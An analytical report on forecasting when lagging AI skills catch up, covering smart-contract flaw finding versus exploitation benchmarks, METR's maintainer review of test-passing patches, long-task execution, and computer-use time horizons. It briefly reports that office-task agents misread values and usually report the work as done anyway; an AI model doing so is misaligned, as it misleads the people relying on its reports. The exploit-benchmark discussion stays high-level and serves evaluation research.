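Which skill is ahead can differ between models even within one row. In *CyberChainBench*, GPT-5.5 has the best score on both skills and is better at exploiting than at finding, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37.2% on finding and only 20.2% on exploiting.

### One flaw under different rules

One of the 22 recent attacks involved a contract with a function that an exchange was supposed to call during a trade to collect payment. The function did not check who was calling, so an attacker could call it directly and take the tokens. Only one of the eight agents, Claude Opus 4.6, reported this flaw, and it then failed to exploit it.

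The same model and flaw can produce three different orderings of the two skills. EVMbench counts a report as finding the flaw, so Opus 4.6's finding is ahead of its exploiting. *BountyBench* requires more than a report, so by its rule the agent has neither found nor exploited the flaw, and the two skills are level. If the agent then received the full report and exploited the flaw, as *BountyBench*'s exploit task allows, exploiting would be ahead.

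Another agent, GLM-5, reported different problems in the same contract and scored nothing. If those problems were real, a scoring rule that accepted any real flaw might have credited it with a find.

### What to fix before drawing a chart

Detection trails exploitation by 27 points in the EVMbench launch scores but leads it by 65 points on the 22 recent attacks. The crossing formula is useful only when both scores come from testing the same agent on the same flaws, with the same scaffold and budget.

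The test also needs to control what information the agent starts with. One workable design scores finding and exploiting separately. The agent writes a report from the code alone, and in a separate run it is given a correct report of each flaw and asked for an exploit. Neither EVMbench nor BountyBench separates the two skills this way, because EVMbench's exploit task includes finding and BountyBench's detection task includes exploiting.

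A test of finding flaws also needs a stopping rule as clear as the one for exploiting them, where the agent can stop once the account is empty. The researchers could tell the agent how many flaws to look for, or make it use its whole budget. They would also have to limit or penalise false alarms, since an agent could otherwise raise its score by reporting every suspicious line. Experts should check the list of flaws before any model is tested, because correcting it later means regrading every model already tested.

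## Passing the tests and writing code that maintainers accept

Researchers can check whether a model's code change passes the tests and then ask the project's maintainers whether they would accept it. Both scores come from the same code, which avoids the main weakness of the smart contract comparisons, where finding and exploiting were measured on different sets of flaws.

In an open-source project, anyone can propose a change by opening a *pull request*, which shows the lines to add or remove. The project's *maintainers* review it, then merge it into the main code, ask for changes or refuse it. Most projects also have an *automated test suite*, a set of small programs that run the code and check that it gives the expected results. A suite can catch only the faults that somebody wrote a test for.

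In one task from *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had to write one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. It used the function for the first line of each long warning but sent the other lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, but if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line would go there. Under the maintainer's criteria, this is grounds for rejecting the code.

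### METR's maintainer review

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the two skills in March 2026. It used patches (proposed code changes) that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark. The models were GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, all released between June 2024 and September 2025. Four maintainers from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who or what had written them.

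The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as refused, so without this adjustment a model could reach parity only if maintainers accepted every patch that passed, which would be nearly impossible.

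Adjusted acceptance averaged 24.2 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed. Acceptance also improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the evidence for this is much weaker because the standard error is 5.5.

Maintainers refused some patches for poor code quality, such as verbose code or a disregard for the project's conventions. Other patches broke something elsewhere, or did not fix the reported bug even though the tests passed. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the bug. Claude Opus 4 improved little in acceptance, but many of its failures were now only about code quality.

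A yes-or-no verdict can't show that kind of progress, so METR tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The result hardly changed, with scores still about half the test scores and rising about 10 points a year more slowly.

METR's most important caveat is that each model had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise and resubmit their patches after reading the reviewer's comments. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks and may have recognised the human patches. Maintainers were also told to ignore whether a patch included proper tests of its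 own, which favoured the models.

The test score has faults too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and the leakage of tasks into training data. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests written to check one particular fix can reject other valid fixes. METR assumed that the tests had rejected no acceptable patches. In a small check, it found wrongly rejected patches for one of 27 issues.

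### What the slopes predict

METR's figures are enough to calculate when acceptance would catch up, though METR did not forecast this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of 95 bugs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed them on 63. A straight line through all five models' test scores rises by about 28 percentage points a year, so adjusted acceptance rose by 18 or 19 points a year. At the end of September 2025, the line for test scores was at about 69% and the line for adjusted acceptance at about 40%.

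The crossing formula divides this 29-point gap by the difference in slopes, −9.6, and gives a date three years in the past. The gap is widening, so the forecast is "no parity".

If acceptance kept rising at the same rate, it would still reach a fixed level. It would reach 69%, the test score in September 2025, about 19 months later, in spring 2027. A persistence forecast, which assumes that the lag stays the same, gives an earlier date of September 2026, because acceptance reached 40% about a year after the test score did.

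Even the "no parity" forecast depends on ignoring the 100% limit on scores. Rising by 28 points a year, the test score reaches 100% in late 2026 and can't go higher. With the same slopes, acceptance would then catch up at the end of 2028.

### Five models are too few

The table shows how the result changes with the data. A positive slope difference means that the test score rose faster and the gap widened.

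| Data | Average gap in points | Slope difference, points a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five, without the 68% adjustment | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Without GPT-5 | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The gap appears in every row, but the slope difference is much less stable. Leaving out GPT-5, which was not the best model on this benchmark when it came out, cuts the slope difference by more than half. On scikit-learn the gap was narrowing, and the lines would cross in about October 2026.

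The range within two standard errors of 9.6 is about −1 to 21, which does not quite rule out a closing gap. Without GPT-5, the range is −20 to 28. Over a year, a 20-point gap would disappear at the low end of that range and more than double at the high end.

These ranges are still too narrow, because they include noise in these particular models' scores but not uncertainty from the choice of models, and they are calculated as if the 68% were exact. With only 47 human patches, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. A model with 27% of its patches accepted would then have an adjusted score between 33% and 49%.

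The same difficulty affects METR's separate data on models' time horizons. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth models to those data. All four describe the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

### Opposite conclusions from the same points

A blogger reanalysed the acceptance rates by leaving out one model at a time, fitting a line to the other four and predicting the missing rate. The typical error was 11.4 points for a rising line, 10.8 for a line with a single step up around the end of 2024, and 10.0 for a flat line. The blogger concluded that models had not become better programmers for over a year.

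That claim is far too strong. Sampling noise alone moves each model's adjusted acceptance by about six points, so a 1.4-point difference between two methods is weak evidence that one is better. A flat line also has an advantage with only four noisy points to fit, because it has one parameter to estimate instead of a sloping line's two. The flat line, which is again the persistence baseline, may be the best available prediction of the next score even if the skill is slowly improving.

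Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, he argued that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a twofold to tenfold gap closes quickly. METR had also converted its scores into time horizons, which measure bugs by how long they take a person to fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes if its patches only had to pass the tests, but only about 8 minutes if a maintainer had to accept them. METR calls this a roughly sevenfold difference. Closing it would take about 2.8 doublings, or 8 to 17 months at Becker's rates.

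This forecast is for a fixed bar, so it could hold even if the gap never closes. But it conflicts with the flat line, because it assumes that acceptance doubles as quickly as other abilities. METR's data don't show whether it does. The 95% interval for the difference between the two doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months, a range that METR itself finds hard to take seriously.

### Models released since late 2025

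The newest model in METR's maintainer review was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many programmers thought the next releases, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, were a large step forward, but nobody appears to have repeated the review with these or any later models.

The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells coding agents. Maintainers of 36 projects helped Lu and colleagues write the tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are *blockers*, faults for which a maintainer would refuse the change, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Test programs and AI graders apply the criteria without a maintainer reviewing the patch, so the benchmark measures whether code meets standards that maintainers wrote in advance.

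On the 100 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score in June 2026, at 34.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 later scored 54.6% on version 1.1, which also gives zero to runs that look up solutions online (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced larger tasks and 43% more blockers. On this version, Opus 5.5 fell to 45.5% and the open model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. A plot of the best score from each version would show acceptance rising by 20 points and then dropping by 9, although the drop came entirely from the harder test.

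Subtracting one benchmark score from another does not give a reliable new estimate of the gap when the benchmarks use different tasks. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra 74.1% on DeepSWE 1.1, another coding benchmark, and 53.3% on FrontierCode 1.1. The difference of 21 points is close to METR's 24, but Cognition's older model SWE-1.7 did better on FrontierCode (42.0%) than on DeepSWE (37.7%). A proper update would take one set of patches and compare the share that passes the behavioural tests with the share that clears every blocker.

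*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) also used blockers, but gave partial credit. It tested models on 100 changes to large codebases. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%. On 80 of the tasks, no model got full marks in all five of its runs. The tasks were chosen because they were hard for current models, so these scores probably understate how often the models would satisfy a maintainer on ordinary work. The scores also come from a single date, so they don't show how fast the models are improving.

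### A company that doubled its output

Other evidence on newer models is about developers who use AI and can correct its code before anyone else sees it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that recent models speed developers up, whereas models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. METR now considers the trial method unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study.

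In June 2025 the technology chief of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by then the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%.

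The 85% merge rate measures how often developers and AI succeed together, with as many revisions as they need, while METR tested a model's first attempt. These are different skills, so the two results need not conflict. The study does suggest that METR's caveat about revision matters a great deal in practice.

Review at the company had also become less demanding. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. He and colleagues warn that the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once review becomes lenient or automated. Reverts are somewhat better evidence, and they are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they miss code that works but is hard to maintain, and poor maintainability was a common reason for rejection in METR's study.

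The study also could not detect a jump in skill from a new model. Developers who used AI did not increase their lead over those who didn't after the release of Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Only 36 developers were still working without AI by the second release, so the estimate is imprecise, and it would miss any improvement that reached everyone at once.

METR expected that maintainers' standards might shift as AI writes and reviews more code. If reviewers ask for less, the acceptance rate can catch up with the test score even if the models don't improve. A later study could check for this by having maintainers review the same human-written patches again. If they accepted 85% of those patches instead of 68%, part of any rise in the models' acceptance rate would be due to more lenient reviewing.

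## Planning a task and carrying it out

Fixing a single bug is a short job. On longer ones, models have often written a sensible plan and then failed somewhere along the way, so people commonly say that AI learns to plan before it learns to execute. One task in XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a test of computer use, is to file an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's guidelines, find the amounts in an email account and a bank account, fill in an old web form and react to a new email that changes the claim. It can fail in three ways:

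- It doesn't know the right steps, or its plan reads well but would not work.
- It can do each step but makes a mistake somewhere among several hundred.
- It could do the job with text and code, but not on a computer screen, where it has to look at images and click.

Each of these has its own lag. By December 2026, the lag in using a screen had closed for short office tasks. Models could follow simple instructions for thousands of steps, but they still failed most screen work that takes a person an hour or more. It is doubtful that planning, in the sense of knowing the steps, was ever as far ahead as it seemed.

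### When every step has to succeed

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that one mistake ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to 0.5 and solving for n gives the length of task that it completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
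| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it makes the tasks the model can complete ten times as long. Halving the error rate roughly doubles that length. If step errors halve every six months, the tenfold gain takes 3.3 halvings, or about 20 months. A forecaster could therefore calculate the lag between doing a step well and doing a long task from the trend in step errors alone.

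The formula underestimates how often an agent succeeds if it notices and corrects its mistakes, and overestimates it if the agent's mistakes lead to more mistakes. The number of steps can also vary. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Its main example is a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent, and one of those was a message sent to the wrong person.

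Differences between tasks can also hide whether the failure rate changes within a task. If a model fails 1% of steps on half of its tasks and 10% on the other half, its average failure rate starts at 5.5% per step. After 20 steps, most runs on the harder tasks have failed, so the average among the surviving runs is 2.2%, even though the rate never changed within any task.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that a constant failure rate fitted METR's data on AI agents well, but in 2026 he concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curves of success against task length cannot support the later conclusion, because constant, falling and even rising rates can all produce the same curve.

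Zhao also tested whether the same step gets harder inside a longer task. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the same first steps in each of four experiments with two open models. The largest cause seemed to be that the models had to search longer lists. A success rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too high for long ones, and a forecast based on it may be too early.

### Following a plan that someone else supplies

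*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested execution alone. Other researchers had found that models fail at simple puzzles once the puzzles get long enough, and had blamed poor reasoning. Sinha and colleagues replied that the models evidently had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many steps before going wrong.

The test gives the model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model only has to execute, because the test provides both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary).

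Almost all the open models in the main experiment got the first step right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a wrong total in more than half of its runs. If its error rate were constant, that would mean about 95% success per step, clearly below its accuracy on the first step.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models did better with a long record, but errors in it hurt their performance just as much. Qwen3 models trained to *think*, or write out their reasoning before answering, did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models did not see their reasoning from earlier turns, which may partly explain the result.

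Thinking also allowed models to do far more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps without writing out its reasoning, while R1, its thinking version, managed over 100. Among leading models, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up lists of up to 120 steps correctly at least 80% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet up to 432 and GPT-5 up to 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 2,000. As with the Lean scaffolds, a trend fitted to earlier models would have missed this jump.

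Sinha and colleagues made no dated forecast, and they acknowledge that doing well on their test is necessary but not sufficient for real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could share the work. A long sum can be shared out in the same way, so METR would not count the test as a long task.

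The study removed planning from the test, so it could not measure planning failures. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues that these failures are also serious. Agents that pick whichever next step looks best commit early to choices they can't undo, and better reasoning about single steps doesn't fix this. In some of the paper's test cases, looking just one step ahead was enough to avoid this mistake.

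### Research ideas before and after the work

A plan can also look better than it is. In an earlier study, expert reviewers preferred research ideas from an AI system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to ideas from human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea, with 24 ideas from the AI system and 19 from humans. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the method. Reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

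| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

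People carried out every idea, so the drop doesn't measure how well a model can carry one out. It shows that reviewers had overrated the AI plans. Before the work was done, they often scored an idea on the assumption that it would succeed. Afterwards they could see whether it had, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. For six AI ideas, a planned evaluation by human raters was dropped because it was too expensive, but excluding those ideas did not change the conclusion. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so other kinds of research might produce a different result.

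A forecaster who measured planning by the first set of scores would have overstated its lead over execution. A follow-up, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), suggests that the order may have reversed in some settings. Its automated system, using Claude 4.5 models, implemented and ran over 90% of AI-written ideas for improving language model training. The paper identifies the shortage of effective ideas as the bottleneck. Running an idea in a prepared environment is easier than the 103 hours of work the experts did, so this doesn't prove that execution has caught up in research generally, and neither study forecast when it would.

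### Time horizons in different fields

Time horizons provide a common scale for comparing screen work with programming. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people's successful attempts at each task, fits an S-curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of that time, and finds the task length at which the curve passes 50%. Forecasts of automated coding use time horizons as an input.

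The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. In computer use, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were doubling at a similar rate, a gap METR described as about two years. Tesla's self-driving system improved more slowly, taking about 20 months per doubling.

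Much of the computer-use estimate is based on OSWorld, a set of short tasks such as duplicating two slides in a presentation. People succeed on about 72% of them and take a median of about 112 seconds, according to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it assumed that success falls with task length as quickly as it does on software tasks. It called the result highly uncertain.

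METR wrote that even fields where AI could replace people only for seconds to minutes "may" reach time horizons of days to weeks within five years. It gave no probability or interval for that forecast, and it did not forecast when computer use would catch up.

### From a ratio to a date

The lag in months is the number of doublings in the ratio multiplied by the months per doubling. A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings and a factor of 100 is 6.6. At four months per doubling, the lag is 21 to 27 months, in line with METR's two years. At seven months, METR's original long-run estimate for software, it is 37 to 46 months. Newer data favour the faster rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's updated figure for software of 131 days per doubling since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. At 131 days, the lag is 23 to 29 months.

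Software time horizons were around 100 minutes in March 2025. If computer-use time horizons double every four months, they should reach that fixed level between December 2026 and June 2027. They will not catch up with software's rising time horizons if both skills double at the same rate.

The forecast can be checked against OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. According to the website CalcSnippets, Anthropic said its Sonnet models had risen from under 15% on OSWorld in late 2024 to 72.5%, the human level, in February 2026. By August, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% and the best agent 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

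METR's assumptions let us roughly convert these scores into time horizons. METR divides the human times by the human success rate, which turns the median of 112 seconds into 2.6 minutes. A model that scores 50% has a time horizon of about 2.6 minutes, and the horizon doubles with each additional 0.6 in log-odds. A score of 86% has log-odds of 1.8, so the horizon doubles three times, to 21 minutes.

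*OSWORLD 2.0* provides a second check, because its median task takes a skilled person 1.6 hours, just under the 100-minute bar. Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, and an agent must pass every one to complete a task. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in June, at 20.6%. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists later scores of 28% for an agent called Sai and 42% for Claude Fable 5.1.

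The last column of the table starts at 2 minutes in March 2025, one-fiftieth of the software figure, and doubles every four months.

| Date in 2026 | Test | Agent | Tasks completed | Estimated time horizon | Expected from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | OSWorld | Claude Sonnet | 72.5% | 8 minutes | 13 minutes |
| June | *OSWORLD 2.0* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 20 minutes | 27 minutes |
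| August | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 21 minutes | 38 minutes |
| August | OSWorld-Verified | Best agent | 90.2% | 34 minutes | 38 minutes |
| September | *OSWORLD 2.0* | Sai | 28% | 33 minutes | 45 minutes |
| September | *OSWORLD 2.0* | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42% | 65 minutes | 45 minutes |

Most of the estimates are somewhat below the trend but well above what a seven-month doubling time would give (11 minutes in August). From March 2025 to August 2026, the time horizon for computer use doubled about every four to five months. METR's extrapolation has therefore held up well so far, though the date for its 100-minute forecast has only just arrived.

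The estimates are crude because they treat every task as having the median length. They also compare results from different versions of the tests. XLANG Lab fixed more than 300 problems to make OSWorld-Verified, and Anthropic changed some tasks and grading for the Fable 5.1 result, which is the only result above the trend.

Computer use could improve more slowly from here. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's software data and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, but do get harder beyond that. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the same pattern holds for computer use, it has just passed through the easier range.

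Task length also predicts success less well on *OSWORLD 2.0* than the conversion assumes. Claude Opus 4.7's overall score corresponds to a time horizon of about 17 minutes. At that horizon, it should complete nearly 40% of half-hour tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed only 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes.

Nobody can say whether the ratio to software has changed, because software, the leading skill, has advanced beyond the range its test can measure well. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

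### The same work on a screen and in code

In 2025, agents seemed to struggle largely with operating the screen itself. METR noted that OSWorld's makers had traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Scores have since risen, but high scores do not prove that agents have learned to use a screen, because many OSWorld tasks don't require one. Epoch AI raises this objection in *OSWorld*, and reports in a longer analysis that agents can accomplish a lot by typing commands and writing short Python programs.

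*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) avoids the problem by giving agents the same work in both forms. The test used 52 tasks in the browser versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The best models scored 98% working only from screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, and about two points more with code tools instead of the browser. Several models lost no points to browser actions.

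On short office tasks, the screen lag has closed, although scores are too close to the maximum to show how much harder using the screen would be on difficult work. Using the screen also costs two to three times as much. Models lose most of the remaining points by misreading values on the page, and they usually report the work as done anyway.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) checked more than 2,800 intermediate goals across over 300 tasks and found that clicking mistakes still cause some agent failures. The best performer, Claude Opus 5, scored 75.7%.

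*OSWORLD 2.0* reports that on hour-long tasks, agents carry out individual actions well but forget stated constraints, miss messages that arrive during the work, guess when they should ask the user, and skip the final check. They spend less than 7% of their effort on noticing and fixing their own errors. A longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, may not be enough to fix this. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that a system can have a huge context window and still keep no memory between sessions.

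The many-steps formula shows roughly how much these problems matter. Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on the short OSWorld tasks, which take about 30 steps, so its implied error rate is 0.6% per step. On *OSWORLD 2.0* it averaged 190 steps when it took one action at a time. The formula predicts that it would complete 32% of those tasks, but it completed 18.5%. The longer tasks were harder than the number of steps alone would suggest, as we would expect from Zhao's experiments.

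Scores for partial completion can hide this difficulty. Fable 5.1 passed 77.9% of the checkpoints but completed only 41.7% of the tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6%, but that is also for partial completion, so it doesn't show whether the model has reached the 100-minute bar.

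## Predicting one skill from a model's general ability

Two or three scores on a lagging skill are too few to fit a reliable trend. But models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and the combined scores from many tests go back years. If most of the difference between models comes from a single general ability, a forecaster can estimate how much of that ability the lagging skill requires and predict when models will reach that level.

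### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known measure of general ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale on which open models recently trailed closed ones by 8 points. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its steepness. σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On a steep benchmark, whose questions are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot.

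Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method resembles comparing students who sat different exams, which works if enough of them sat more than one. The fit uses no information about release dates or computing power. Epoch AI scales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Only differences between values are meaningful.

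Using one ability number per model, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, though it had been fitted to those same scores. In a harder test, Ho and colleagues used ability to predict time horizon, which was not an input. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models in METR's data and checked it on the rest. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

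### From difficulty to months

Suppose that the leading skill's benchmark has difficulty D₁, the lagging skill's has difficulty D₂, and both are equally steep. A model reaches any given score on the second benchmark when its ability is D₂ − D₁ points higher than it needed to be for the first. If the best models gain g points a year, then

lag in years = (D₂ − D₁) / g

Published estimates of the growth rate differ, so it needs checking before use. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at about 15 points a year since April 2024, which gives a lag of 8 months between two benchmarks 10 points apart. Its latest estimate, using data as of 1 September 2026, is 14 points a year, which makes the lag 8.6 months.

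This calculation is less sensitive to error than the crossing formula, which divides by a small difference between two uncertain slopes. This one divides by a single slope, the growth rate, which is estimated from many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues estimated growth at 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If the two difficulties were known exactly, the same relative uncertainty would put the 8.6-month lag between 7 and 10.5 months.

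Estimates of a benchmark's difficulty are often unreliable, especially for a skill that has barely appeared. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores provide little information about how hard the benchmark is. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make the predicted lag too long.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues more broadly that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, and badly for those it can't do at all. As an example, he reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could do, which has no entry for programming or mathematics. He would instead estimate a task's difficulty from first principles, for example from the computing power and experience a human brain needs for it. This method may indicate which skills will come late,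 but it is far too coarse to estimate a lag of 8 months.

Another objection is that the size of an index point depends on modelling assumptions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where 15 points need not be the same increment everywhere on the scale. This doesn't affect the measurement of a past lag, since stretching the scale would not change the dates on which models passed 140 and 150. It affects a forecast more, because the forecast assumes that the next ten points will take as long as the last ten.

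### Why equally steep curves never cross

The table shows two invented benchmarks with difficulties of 140 and 150 and a steepness of 0.15. If general ability rises 14 points a year, each row is 8.6 months after the one above.

| Ability of the best model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 18% | 5% | 14 |
| 140 | 50% | 18% | 32 |
| 150 | 82% | 50% | 32 |
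| 160 | 95% | 82% | 14 |
| 170 | 99% | 95% | 4 |

The gap between the two scores widens and then shrinks while the lag stays at 8.6 months, and the harder benchmark's score is always lower. In log-odds, the gap is α(D₂ − D₁), which is 1.5 in every row. When both benchmarks have the same steepness, the model can therefore predict a lag, but it can never predict that the harder benchmark's score will overtake the easier one's.

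If the benchmarks differ in steepness, their curves cross once, at an ability of

C = (α₁D₁ − α₂D₂) / (α₁ − α₂)

In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML, which tests programming on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a steepness of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a steepness of 0.21. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. The expected ARC-AGI score overtakes the WeirdML score at an ability of 145.4, which Epoch AI's trend for the best models passed in April 2025.

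The lag between ARC-AGI and WeirdML depends on the score. Models should reach 25% on ARC-AGI about seven months after they do on WeirdML, but they should reach 75% about seven months earlier. A forecaster who knew only that the two benchmarks were equally difficult would have predicted no lag.

### A lag in mathematics

Epoch AI's published scores allow a check on two real tests, a mock version of the AIME contest and the much harder FrontierMath. Models that scored near 25% on the mock AIME had an average ability of about 134. GPT-5, at its medium setting, scored 25% on FrontierMath with an ability of 150. At 14 points a year, the 16-point difference corresponds to a lag of 14 months.

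The actual lag was 11 months. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini were the first models in the data to pass 25% on the mock AIME, in September 2024, and GPT-5 was the first to do so on FrontierMath, in August 2025. The lag was shorter than predicted because the best score on the mock AIME jumped from below 25% to well above it. At its high setting, o1-mini scored 47% and had an ability of 137, only 13 points below the level needed for 25% on FrontierMath. Gaining 13 points takes 11 months at that growth rate.

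This check was made in hindsight and uses a growth rate estimated partly from the same months. But it does show that a lag in calendar time depends on when developers happen to release models, which the formula leaves out.

### Six ways to forecast a benchmark

Pimpale and colleagues had already tested general ability as a forecasting tool in February 2025. One measure they used was *Elo*, a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other was the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. They calculated it without the benchmark they wanted to predict.

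They split 38 models with scores on six benchmarks into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on.

When a model's general ability was known, its benchmark score was fairly predictable. The typical error was 6.8 points with the principal component and 8.0 with Elo, against 14.6 with the release date alone. But a forecaster doesn't know a future model's ability, so Pimpale and colleagues also tested forecasts that predicted ability along a straight line and then converted it to a score with an S-curve. The table gives the typical error in points for the best models.

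| Starting point | Straight to the score | By way of Elo | By way of the principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
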